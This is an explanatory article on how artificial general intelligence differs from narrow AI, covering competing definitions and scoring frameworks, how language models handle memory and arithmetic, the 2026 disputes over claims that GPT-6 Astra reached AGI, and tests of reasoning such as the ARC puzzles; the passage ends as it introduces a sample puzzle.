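# How artificial general intelligence differs from narrow AI: reasoning, recall, calculation and skilled hands

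## Narrow AI, general AI and the idea of combining human and computer strengths

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things that people do with their minds. For most of its history the field produced narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, whose skill does not carry over to others. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a system that can learn and perform the range of tasks people can. There is no agreed test for AGI. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman spoke of an AGI era. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither of them had named a definition or a test.

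### What makes a system narrow

Chess is the usual example of narrow AI. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997 by searching through the legal moves, the possible replies, the answers to those replies and so on, at about 200 million positions a second. It scored the positions at the end of each sequence with a formula that IBM's engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters, then played the move whose worst outcome scored highest. The system was built only for chess. Its move generator contained the rules for bishops and pawns, and its formula weighed things like the safety of the king. Deep Blue could not play draughts, which Kasparov could have played after a minute's explanation.

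AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. It learned to do this from proteins whose shapes laboratories had already measured, not from hand-written rules of folding, and it worked well enough to win its makers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But it cannot plan an experiment to check its own prediction or read a paper reporting the result. Given an English sentence, it could at best treat the letters as amino acids and predict a shape. Learning from data, by itself, therefore does not make a system general. A Taipei Times article (2025) described AlphaFold as far beyond human level at one highly specific task.

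A narrow system can therefore be strong, and a very high score on one task is poor evidence of breadth. In the 2025 Science Friday radio interview *‘Artificial General Intelligence’ Is Apparently Coming. What Is It?*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute recalled that people used to think a machine would need general intelligence to play chess at grandmaster level. Deep Blue did it without general intelligence. Mitchell added that the same had happened with speech recognition and then with conversation.

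IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence*, a reference page from the engineers' association, distinguishes general AI by transfer, meaning that the system learns new skills efficiently and carries knowledge from one setting to another without its makers retraining it for each task. In January 2025, Mitchell placed ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, somewhere between narrow and general AI. It was more general than Deep Blue, but it could not do the range of things people do. Mitchell also noted that companies tend to add the word "cognitive" to the definition of general AI, so a system could meet it without being able to do physical work such as plumbing.

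An old objection to the idea of general AI is that people are not general either. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, collected versions of it, including a thought experiment from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Suppose a surgeon cuts the optic nerve and reconnects its million or so fibres in a random order. The brain receives the same information in scrambled form, and LeCun thinks that even an infant's brain would never learn to see as well from it. A learning program with no built-in assumption about which pixels are neighbours would learn equally well from either arrangement. The objection seems right within limits. It shows that "general", in AGI, means roughly "as broad as a person", and that a person's breadth is more a convenient yardstick than a natural limit.

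### Where the term came from

In a 1997 article about future technology and its dangers, the physicist Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could serve wherever industry or war would otherwise need a human mind. Few people took up the phrase. Its wider use goes back to a collection on broadly capable AI that the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing around 2002. The working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" in reply to an email Goertzel had sent to friends. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's article only some years later.

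Sources give different dates for the book. Goertzel gives 2005, and most others give 2007. *Artificial General Intelligence*, a Temple University page by the AI researcher Pei Wang, gives 2006, the year of a first workshop with about 40 participants. According to Wang, many of these researchers saw AGI as the original goal of AI and added the "G" because work on single problems had taken over the old name.

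Goertzel had also considered the term "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using for much the same thing. The philosopher John Searle had already used that phrase for the thesis, which he rejected, that a computer running the right program would really have a mind. AGI describes what a system can do, so a system could qualify as AGI even if it remained unclear whether it had a mind.

Goertzel and Pennachin's own definition, which TRT World's *What's AGI, the AI frontier that promises super-intelligence in machines?* reprints, covers self-understanding, self-control and the ability to solve varied problems, including ones unknown to the system when it was built. It does not mention memory, arithmetic or manual skill; those criteria come from other sources.

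### The popular description

Outside the research field, people often describe AGI as combining a person's flexible reasoning with a computer's near-instant recall and very fast arithmetic. On this view, such a machine could fill any human role if it also controlled robots as dexterous as people. The journalist Nick Heath described AGI in roughly this way in an explainer for the technology site ZDNet in about 2018. According to an article on the website of SPE, the petroleum engineers' society, skull size and the body's small energy supply limit human intelligence, while an AGI would digest more physics papers in a second than a person could in a thousand lifetimes. TechTarget's *What is artificial general intelligence AGI* attributes the machine's advantage over people to its access to huge data sets and the speed at which it processes them.

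Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* opens with the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's 1970 prediction that machines would soon read Shakespeare and grease a car. In an older article for Scientific American, the roboticist Hans Moravec expected robots to have the abilities of a lizard by 2010, enough to vacuum and take out the garbage, and expected a freely moving machine with human intellect by 2040.

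Combining human and computer strengths requires more than human-level performance. In *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2021) imagines a company that invites the public to try its new human-level AI. A visitor asks it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise a phone number. It fails at both, and the company replies that most people would fail too. That reply is fair if the company claimed only human-level AI, but not under the popular description of general AI, which combines the strengths of humans and computers.

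The description also dates from before 2020. When Heath wrote, the impressive systems were narrow ones like Deep Blue and the first version of AlphaFold, and nobody had a system that could reason broadly to examine. Even in April 2020, *An executive primer on artificial general intelligence* (Berruti, Nel and Whiteman, 2020) told executives that human-like AGI might not be imminent. So it was natural to imagine reasoning as one more program that would some day be installed on a machine that could already remember and calculate. The SPE article makes this inference: "Because AGI will run on computers, it will suffer none of these constraints." Whether that follows depends on how computers remember and calculate, and on how today's AI systems use them.

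### How a computer stores and multiplies, and how people do

A computer stores everything as bits, each a 0 or a 1. A bit is typically a low or high voltage, which the circuits restore to fully low or fully high at each step so that small disturbances do not build up. Memory is a long row of numbered locations. Ordinary software stores a phone number at a known location and reads back the same digits a year later.

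Calculation works on the same bits. The processor copies them from memory into registers, a handful of very fast storage slots, and passes them through logic circuits. *Hardware and Its Implications*, a chapter of a programming book, describes this as all a processor does at the lowest level. Simple gates output a 1 or a 0 depending on their inputs, and engineers combine gates into circuits that add and multiply.

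To work out Yampolskiy's sum, 317 × 913, a computer uses the binary form of 913, which is 512 + 256 + 128 + 16 + 1. Multiplying a binary number by 512 shifts it nine places to the left, just as multiplying a decimal number by 1,000 shifts it three places. The circuit therefore makes five shifted copies of 317, equal to 162,304, 81,152, 40,576, 5,072 and 317, and adds them to get 289,421. On a chip that ticks three billion times a second, this takes about a nanosecond, and the answer is the same every time. A 64-bit register can hold whole numbers only up to about 18 quintillion, and the usual number format rounds some fractions, such as 0.1, but programmers know exactly where these limits are and can write software that goes past them.

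A person doing the same sum in their head has to work out 3 × 317 = 951, 10 × 317 = 3,170 and 900 × 317 = 285,300, remembering each result, and then add all three without losing a digit. The difficulty is mostly in remembering the partial results. Working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about, has room for about four items, according to an estimate the psychologist Nelson Cowan published in 2001. Each partial result competes for that room with the step in progress. The sum is easy on paper because the partial results can be written down. Training also helps. Yampolskiy mentions people who have used special techniques to memorise 100,000 digits of pi, though this takes years of effort and a cheap phone can store the digits at once.

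Moravec, quoted by Yampolskiy, compares human abilities to a landscape and computers to a slowly rising flood. Rote memory and arithmetic are the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and dealing with other people are the peaks. The lowlands flooded first, and in 1998 Moravec saw the water reaching the foothills. The popular description more or less assumes that whatever kind of system comes next will keep the abilities computers already have.

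### What a language model is

The systems that people now call AGI, or nearly AGI, are mostly built around a language model, a neural network trained to predict text. A neural network is a long calculation whose behaviour depends on its parameters, numbers that are adjusted during training and store what the network has learned. Large models have many billions of parameters.

Before the model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, chunks that are often part of a word or a few digits, and gives each one a number. The network combines these numbers with its parameters through a huge number of multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for every token that might come next. During training, the developers run this on vast amounts of existing text, and after each prediction a procedure adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next a little more probable.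 Later training rewards the model for following instructions and solving problems. When someone uses the finished model, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again for the next one.

The context window is the text the model can process at one time. It is the closest thing the model has to working memory, though it holds far more than a person's, and current models can take in whole books. The model loses any text outside the window unless training left a trace of it in the parameters or other software kept a copy.

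A model can also use its context window as scratch paper. If it writes out intermediate steps before its answer, known as a chain of thought, those steps become part of the text from which it predicts the rest. To multiply 317 by 913, it might write down 951, 3,170 and 285,300 and then add them, which helps it much as paper helps a person. In tool use, the model instead writes a request to ordinary software, such as a calculator, a search engine or a program it has just written. The software runs, and its output is added to the context window as text. A model that runs in a loop, in which it acts, sees the result and acts again, is called an agent.

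The harness is the software around a model that feeds it inputs, keeps its notes and runs its tools, and it can greatly affect performance. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. According to the AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the test organisers' standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Whether a model is general can therefore depend on how much of the surrounding software counts as part of it.

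### What the network does not inherit

A language model without tools, given the phone number and the sum, still runs on an exact computer. The computer stores each parameter at a numbered place, reads back the same bits, and can copy the whole model to another machine without changing one. But no numbered place holds the phone number. If the number was in the training text, it survives only as a slight influence on a great many parameters, which also carry traces of everything else the model learned. In the textbook Deep Learning with Python, François Chollet describes such models as big curves fitted to data, and grants that a curve like this is "a kind of database". Unlike an ordinary database, a fitted curve gives an answer at every point, including the points between the data. A model asked for a number it saw once may therefore produce the right digits, or digits that merely look like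 a phone number.

A neural network runs on a computer, but it does not automatically have the computer's exact memory or arithmetic. When a language model is asked to multiply 317 by 913, the processor carries out billions of multiplications with tiny, predictable rounding errors, but none of them need be 317 times 913. They are multiplications of the model's parameters, and they produce a probability for each possible next token. If the most probable tokens spell out the correct answer, 289,421, that is because training shaped the parameters to make them so. A calculator gives the model access to the computer's arithmetic, provided the model uses it when needed, enters the right figures and copies the result correctly.

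## Choosing a definition to judge by

A language model that uses a calculator will multiply 317 by 913 correctly, but people disagree about whether that should count towards general intelligence. OpenAI defines AGI by the work a system gets done, so under its definition a model may use a calculator just as an accountant may. Researchers who take their tests from human psychology are often stricter, and think some kinds of outside help hide the fact that the model lacks an ability. Two people can therefore agree on every test result for a system and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

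In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) sort existing definitions of AGI by whether a system must already be able to do tasks or only be able to learn them. They also sort them by which tasks count, from any task at all to the important ones that people can do.

### Every possible environment

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI to Goertzel, published the widest definition with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). In words, it is that "intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ..." "Agent" here means anything that acts and receives feedback. Legg and Hutter also gave a formula:

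Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π (pi) is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it picks its next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a maze or a game. It responds to each action with something for the agent to observe and a numerical reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate, with rewards scaled so that the total never exceeds 1.
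- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

Suppose one environment needs a 10-bit program and another needs a 20-bit program, though real programs would be much longer. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/1,048,576. An agent that collects the full reward in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one adds about 0.00098 to its score, while an agent with the opposite results adds about 0.00000095. Deep Blue would collect reward in chess and almost nowhere else, so its total would be tiny however well it played.

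This definition is attractive because it needs no list of tasks and no comparison with people. But nobody can calculate a real system's score, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. The length of a description also depends on the programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that for any agent a computer can run, some choice of language gives it very nearly the highest possible score. Researchers have tried to build practical versions. One listed by the AGI Society, José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe's Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, automatically generates interactive environments and measures how well an agent adapts to them. For someone judging a commercial system, the formula is mainly useful for showing precisely why one spectacular result is weak evidence of generality.

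### How efficiently a system learns

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. Chollet argues that skill alone proves little, because developers can produce it by building knowledge of the task into the system or giving it enormous amounts of practice. The definition therefore accounts for the system's priors (what it knew before it started), its experience (the practice it had) and the generalisation difficulty (how far the test departs from what it practised). In simplified form, the score for a task is the generalisation difficulty divided by the sum of priors and experience.

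Suppose two systems start with no relevant knowledge and reach the same standard at a new board game, one after 50 practice games and the other after 5 million. A test of playing strength would rate them equal. Chollet counts the relevant information each system used, so if each game supplied the same amount, the first system would be 100,000 times as efficient.

This definition fits the idea of transfer better than a test of finished skill does, and it gives a sensible result for AlphaFold. It is hard to apply to a language model, because a model trained on much of the public internet has a vast store of prior knowledge and nobody can say exactly which parts of it bear on a given puzzle. Test designers reduce this problem by writing puzzles that need very little background knowledge, but such puzzles are less like most real work. Also, a fast learner may not be able to do much yet. A bright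 teenager learns quickly but cannot perform surgery, and an employer hiring a surgeon cares about both learning speed and current skill.

### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's founding charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits this definition into breadth across kinds of work and enough autonomy to work without a person directing each action. The idea is older than OpenAI. In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed that a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do the tasks people are paid to do.

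The definition appeals to anyone who cares about the effects of AI, since it concerns results and not how the system gets them. It is also loose. "Most" could refer to tasks, jobs or wages, which can give different answers, and "humans" could mean the average worker or the best one. Since the charter does not exclude physical work, a system confined to a computer has to outperform humans at enough other work to make up for the physical jobs it cannot do. Goldfeder and colleagues add that nobody can assess the definition properly, because the list of valuable tasks keeps growing.

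OpenAI has not kept to one wording. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), Brockman used "systems generally smarter than humans", which does not mention work. The outlet attributes the phrase to the charter, but it comes from a 2023 OpenAI post. Fortune (2024) reported that in July 2024 OpenAI showed its employees a five-step scale that runs from chatbots, through human-level problem solving, agents and systems that help with invention, to AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. The company did not mark any step as AGI.

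Another option is to define AGI by the profit a system can generate, and OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered a threshold of $100 billion. Profit is easy to measure, but Hendrycks, Song and colleagues object in *A Definition of AGI* (2025) that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can also make billions.

The economist Basil Halperin suggests looking for signs of AGI in interest rates. If investors expected AI to speed up economic growth, they would also expect higher real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. Roytburg (2026) explains in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that, by Halperin's rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of growth adds about one point to real rates, so growth of 10% would go with real rates near 10%. Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, and Halperin attributes part of the rise to data centre spending, but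 the release of GPT-6 Astra added little. Interest rates are useful evidence of what investors expect but much weaker evidence of what a system can do, because investors may expect businesses to adopt it slowly, or may be wrong.

### Breadth and performance as separate scales

Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and other researchers at Google DeepMind tried to avoid a single threshold in *Levels of AGI* (2023). They rate a system's performance separately from its breadth. The performance scale starts at level 0, with no AI, and has five levels above that:

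- Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person.
- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult.
- Expert: at least as good as the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
- Virtuoso: at least as good as the 99th percentile.
- Superhuman: better than everyone.

Morris and colleagues sorted systems by breadth into two columns, narrow and general. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In the narrow column, they put Deep Blue at virtuoso level and AlphaFold at superhuman level. They put the ChatGPT of 2023 in the general column, but at emerging, the lowest AI level. Rating breadth and performance separately lets us say that ChatGPT was far broader than Deep Blue but far worse at its tasks than Deep Blue was at chess. They also rated what a system could do, whether or not anyone had put it to work, so slow adoption would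 not lower its rating.

The table is hard to fill in. Morris and colleagues did not fix a list of tasks, and a claim about the 90th percentile requires testing skilled adults on every task, which is expensive. A system also gets its general rating by reaching the level on most tasks, so a "competent" system could still fail badly at something important.

### Ten abilities from human psychology

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in its range of mental abilities and its skill in each. They base their list of tasks on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that underlies most of the major individually administered intelligence tests. Psychologists developed it through more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly.

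From this theory the team took ten broad abilities and gave each one 10 points, so that 100 points means AGI. Within each ability they describe tasks and do not rely on one fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. That protects the score against developers who train on a published test, although two graders may come to different totals. These are the points they gave to two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025):

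| Ability (10 points each) | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From spelling to long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
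| Long-term memory storage | Keeping what it has just learned | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent and accurate access to stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quick performance of simple tasks | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The total rose by 30 points. Reasoning contributed 7 of them, mathematics 6, hearing 6, reading and writing 4, vision 4, working memory 2 and general knowledge 1. Scores for the other three abilities did not change. For retrieval, both models received 4 of the 6 points for fluency and none of the 4 for avoiding made-up answers.

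The scores of zero for long-term storage matter most here. The tasks include recalling the gist of a story, repeating a short sequence exactly after a delay, and remembering a user's correction and applying it later without a reminder. People do these things routinely. A language model's parameters normally stop changing when training ends, so the model by itself retains nothing new once a conversation has left the context window.

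GPT-5's total of 57% included full marks for mathematics and none for storage, but a reader who sees only the total could easily imagine a system about half as good as an educated adult at everything. Suppose a later model scored 10 on every other ability and still 0 on storage. Its total would be 90%, but as an office assistant it would need the job explained again every morning. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar 90% system as having a form of amnesia, and recommend that people report the whole profile along with the total.

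The overall score also depends on the weights. The same test results would give GPT-5 63% if storage were left out (57 of the remaining 90 points), but 44% if storage counted for 30 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70 equally. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. They also compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part, but adding the scores lets strong abilities make up for weak ones. Multiplying the ten scores instead would give both models zero.

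Workarounds, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions", can hide weaknesses in a model's memory from users. Developers paste material into a long context window so that working memory does the job of long-term storage, or they attach a search engine because the model's own retrieval is unreliable. The team objects that long contexts are expensive and do not scale to weeks of accumulated work, and that looking up a fact in a database is different from learning through experience. Someone who cares only about results could reply that people also keep diaries and use libraries. That reply seems reasonable for a job that notes can support, but it does not work for one that requires the worker to get better with practice.

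A bigger uncertainty is whether a framework based on human abilities suits a machine. People who can do calculus can almost always remember yesterday's meeting, so a tester can sample some abilities and assume the rest. GPT-5 does not fit that pattern. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out that tests designed for people can also overstate or understate a test taker's ability. A test taker may find a shortcut, like Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to nonverbal cues. It may also fail only because the procedure is unfamiliar.

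OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4 and GPT-5, most notably with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so neither set of scores describes a current system. In August 2026 the project page for Hendrycks and colleagues' definition still gave totals only for those two models. The 57% figure is best read as an example of how the method works, not as a guide to what today's models would score.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

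In March 2026 Google DeepMind researchers, again including Legg, published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI: A Cognitive Framework*. Fortune (2026) presented it as an attempt to define and test for general intelligence more scientifically. Its ten faculties are perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Metacognition means knowing how reliable one's own thinking is. Executive functions include planning and holding back a first impulse.

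In the evaluation protocol, testers first give the AI system a broad set of tasks for each faculty, using questions kept private so that the system cannot have trained on them. They then give the same tasks to a broad sample of adults and place the system's results within the range of human results. A system that did better on the memory tasks than 80% of adults, for instance, would be at the 80th percentile for memory. This produces a profile with ten entries, one for each faculty, rather than a single percentage.

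This deals with a problem in Hendrycks's method, where 10 points stands for mastery by a "highly proficient" educated person, but nobody has to find and test such a person. Ratings also depend heavily on the comparison group. A system that beats the median adult at writing contracts may be far worse than the median lawyer, so it could do very well under the 2026 protocol and poorly on the 2023 levels, which use skilled adults. The framework was published before good tests existed for all ten faculties. DeepMind and Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests, offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of five of them: learning, attention, metacognition, executive functions and social cognition.

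### Matching a definition to the popular description

None of these definitions closely matches the popular description of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out bodily skills, and so do the 2023 levels. Measuring systems against humans also undervalues what a computer adds. A system that multiplies without error a billion times gets the same 2 points for arithmetic as one that matches an educated adult, even though the popular description includes a computer's accuracy and speed. The charter's focus on work comes closest to the idea of filling any human role, but a system that outperformed people at 60% of valuable work would meet the charter's standard of "most" and still be unable to fill many roles.

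Someone judging a system against the popular description therefore needs different standards for different parts of the description, because a single total score would mix them up. It makes sense to compare the system's reasoning with people's. Its recall and arithmetic should be compared with an ordinary database or calculator, since these surpassed people long ago. The claim about jobs needs to be tested on whole jobs, and the claim about robots needs physical tests.

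### The claims of September 2026

The dispute over GPT-6 Astra began at its launch on 3 September. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman told journalists he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Brockman expected people to later date the creation of AGI to "about this time", possibly to this model. OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials.

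Huang announced on X on 6 September that AGI had arrived, with no such hedges. Brockman reshared the post and wrote that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). Brockman's wording fits any of three models, so it is hard to read as the result of a test.

Nvidia had sold the chips that trained Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, so Huang had a commercial reason to make the announcement, though that does not make it false. He had also declared AGI before, including on Lex Fridman's podcast in March, where the test was whether an AI could create a billion-dollar company. He did not mention that test in September. Gil Luria, an analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, thought Astra could pass it in theory, but called that hypothetical until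 one person built such a company with an AI model or an agent built one unaided.

The AGI Society responded on 10 September by comparing Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. These include Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, Nilsson's employment test, and Steve Wozniak's coffee test, which requires a machine to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. They also include newer measures such as ARC-AGI and the DeepMind levels. The Society found evidence on several dimensions of general intelligence. Astra's scores ranged from 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, to 41.4% on a test of automating office workflows. The Society had no direct evidence for other tests. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers cannot explain,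 it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

The Society also asked which system deserves the credit. Around the same time, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra generated the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The Society cautioned that the proof was still subject to independent scrutiny. Even if the proof is right, the other model discovered it, so the discovery can support a claim that "AI" has reached AGI but not a claim that GPT-6 Astra has.

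### Marcus's ten tasks

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims made for language models, complained that Huang had given no evidence and no definition. Marcus pointed instead to a list of ten tasks from his December 2024 bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. The two published the list in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* and agreed that success on eight of the tasks would be strong evidence of generality.

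Marcus and Brundage expect ordinary adults to manage four of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film and learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours. Two are at expert level: writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description. The other four are at the limit of what any person can do: writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and turning arbitrary published proofs into a form a computer can check. The judges may allow about a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's labour for each task, but they will not accept ten separate systems. Marcus and Brundage excluded physical tasks, partly to keep the bet from depending on advances in hardware.

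A system that did all of the ordinary and expert tasks would have six successes, and to reach eight it would still need two of the four tasks that almost no human can do. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several items look more like superintelligence than AGI. It adds that Marcus had helped to write *A Definition of AGI*, which sets a lower bar. The objection is fair if the list is a minimum requirement, but Marcus and Brundage agreed only that eight successes would be strong evidence for generality. A system with six or seven could still be general.

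On the day Astra launched, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that the model was, by several reports, a genuine advance, and that he knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. A few days later, he told Huang that Astra had succeeded at one or two. The count will probably keep changing, so a verdict based on the list needs a date.

Others reached the same conclusion for different reasons. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that Astra would surely fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do, a prediction about consistency more than breadth. Halperin, who used the educated-adult standard, said that AI had "absolutely" not reached AGI, and described asking GPT-5.6 to move some old playlists from iTunes to Spotify. The model did it, but Halperin had to supervise for three hours. One task with the model before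 Astra is weak evidence, but it illustrates why the charter includes the words "highly autonomous".

### Is "general" the wrong goal?

Some critics would drop the term AGI. Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that it has no precise meaning and that companies define it to suit their finances. The shifting tests used for Astra give this some support. The argument is weaker against Hendrycks and colleagues, whose tasks are specific enough that outsiders can run them and that the researchers themselves can get a disappointing result.

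Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv have a deeper objection. They argue, as LeCun did with the scrambled optic nerve, that human intelligence is not general, so a definition that takes people as the model of generality contradicts itself. Evolution made people good at what they needed for survival, such as walking and seeing. They give the example of Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player ever, who loses to programs that are not especially difficult to write. This suggests to them that humans as a species are bad at chess and cannot notice it by comparing themselves with one another.

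Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied in December 2025 that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They see the brain as general in the same way as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. In their view, the brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people always have limited time and memory, and so can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems.

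Both sides seem to be right, since the brain probably is general in Hassabis's idealised sense and people are certainly specialised in practice. But an employer choosing between a person and a machine doesn't care about tasks that neither could ever learn. If "general" means only "as broad as a person", the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues is awkwardly named but not contradictory.

Goldfeder and colleagues also use the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, to argue that true generality is not feasible and that specialists will win. The theorem shows that no problem-solving method beats the others on average over all possible problems, but it gives every problem equal weight, including those with no pattern. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments, so one agent can do better than another overall. Goldfeder and colleagues' more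 practical argument is that resources are limited, so an AI that folds both proteins and laundry will not match a specialist at folding proteins unless it contains specialised parts. That exception is important because a general system can call AlphaFold as a tool, as it calls a calculator.

Their alternative is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to outperform people at any task people can do and learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills, which is close to Chollet's idea but without the human benchmark. They leave open what counts as useful, so two judges could still disagree about whether a system qualifies.

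In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), the philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel suggest replacing the yes-or-no question with degrees of generality. They grade an agent's generality alongside its autonomy, its efficacy (how much it can affect its surroundings) and the complexity of its goals. This fills a gap in the 2023 levels, which have a detailed scale for performance but only two columns for breadth. It would also let someone describe Astra as much more general than GPT-4 without first deciding whether Astra is AGI.

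The usual objection to grading AGI is that some decisions need a yes or no. A contract whose terms change when AGI arrives needs a clear threshold, which may be why OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered a profit figure. Such a contract can still use grades, but the parties have to agree in advance which grade triggers the change and who assigns it.

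## Testing reasoning on unfamiliar problems

Of the abilities in the popular description, only reasoning still has people as its natural standard. Tests of human-like reasoning usually require working out a rule from a few examples, applying it to a case unlike any of them, and planning several steps ahead when the problem needs it. A child does this after watching two rounds of an unfamiliar card game. A model can produce the same answers without reasoning this way if its training data included the problem or a very similar one.

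### Setting up a fair test

Testers need problems that the model has not seen, and these are surprisingly hard to find. In October 2025, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, OpenAI's then vice president of science, Kevin Weil, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had found solutions that mathematicians had already published. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, had not known about these solutions. Finding forgotten papers is useful but provides little evidence of reasoning.

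Testers also need a human baseline, meaning people's scores on the same items, because most adults may fail a puzzle that looks easy to its designer. Chollet's definition of intelligence depends on how efficiently a system learns, so testers should also record how many examples the system saw and how much each answer cost.

Even when the questions are private, a developer can train a model on thousands of similar ones. One way to check for this is to write new problems after training has ended. OpenAI did so with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scored 100% on the original test and 39% on flaws from the previous three months. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Earlier exposure may not explain the whole drop, because the newer flaws may be harder to exploit. Either way,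 the original score greatly overestimates Astra's performance on new flaws.

### The ARC puzzles

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests with these problems in mind, and published the first, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows the solver a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, usually three, and then a new input grid. The solver has two attempts to produce the matching output exactly. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), every puzzle follows its own rule and needs no language or factual knowledge, only ideas that children have by about the age of four, such as objects and simple counting. People see the grids in colour, while a language model typically receives them as rows of digits, one digit per colour.

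Here is a small puzzle in the same format. A 0 is an empty cell, and slashes separate the rows from top to bottom.
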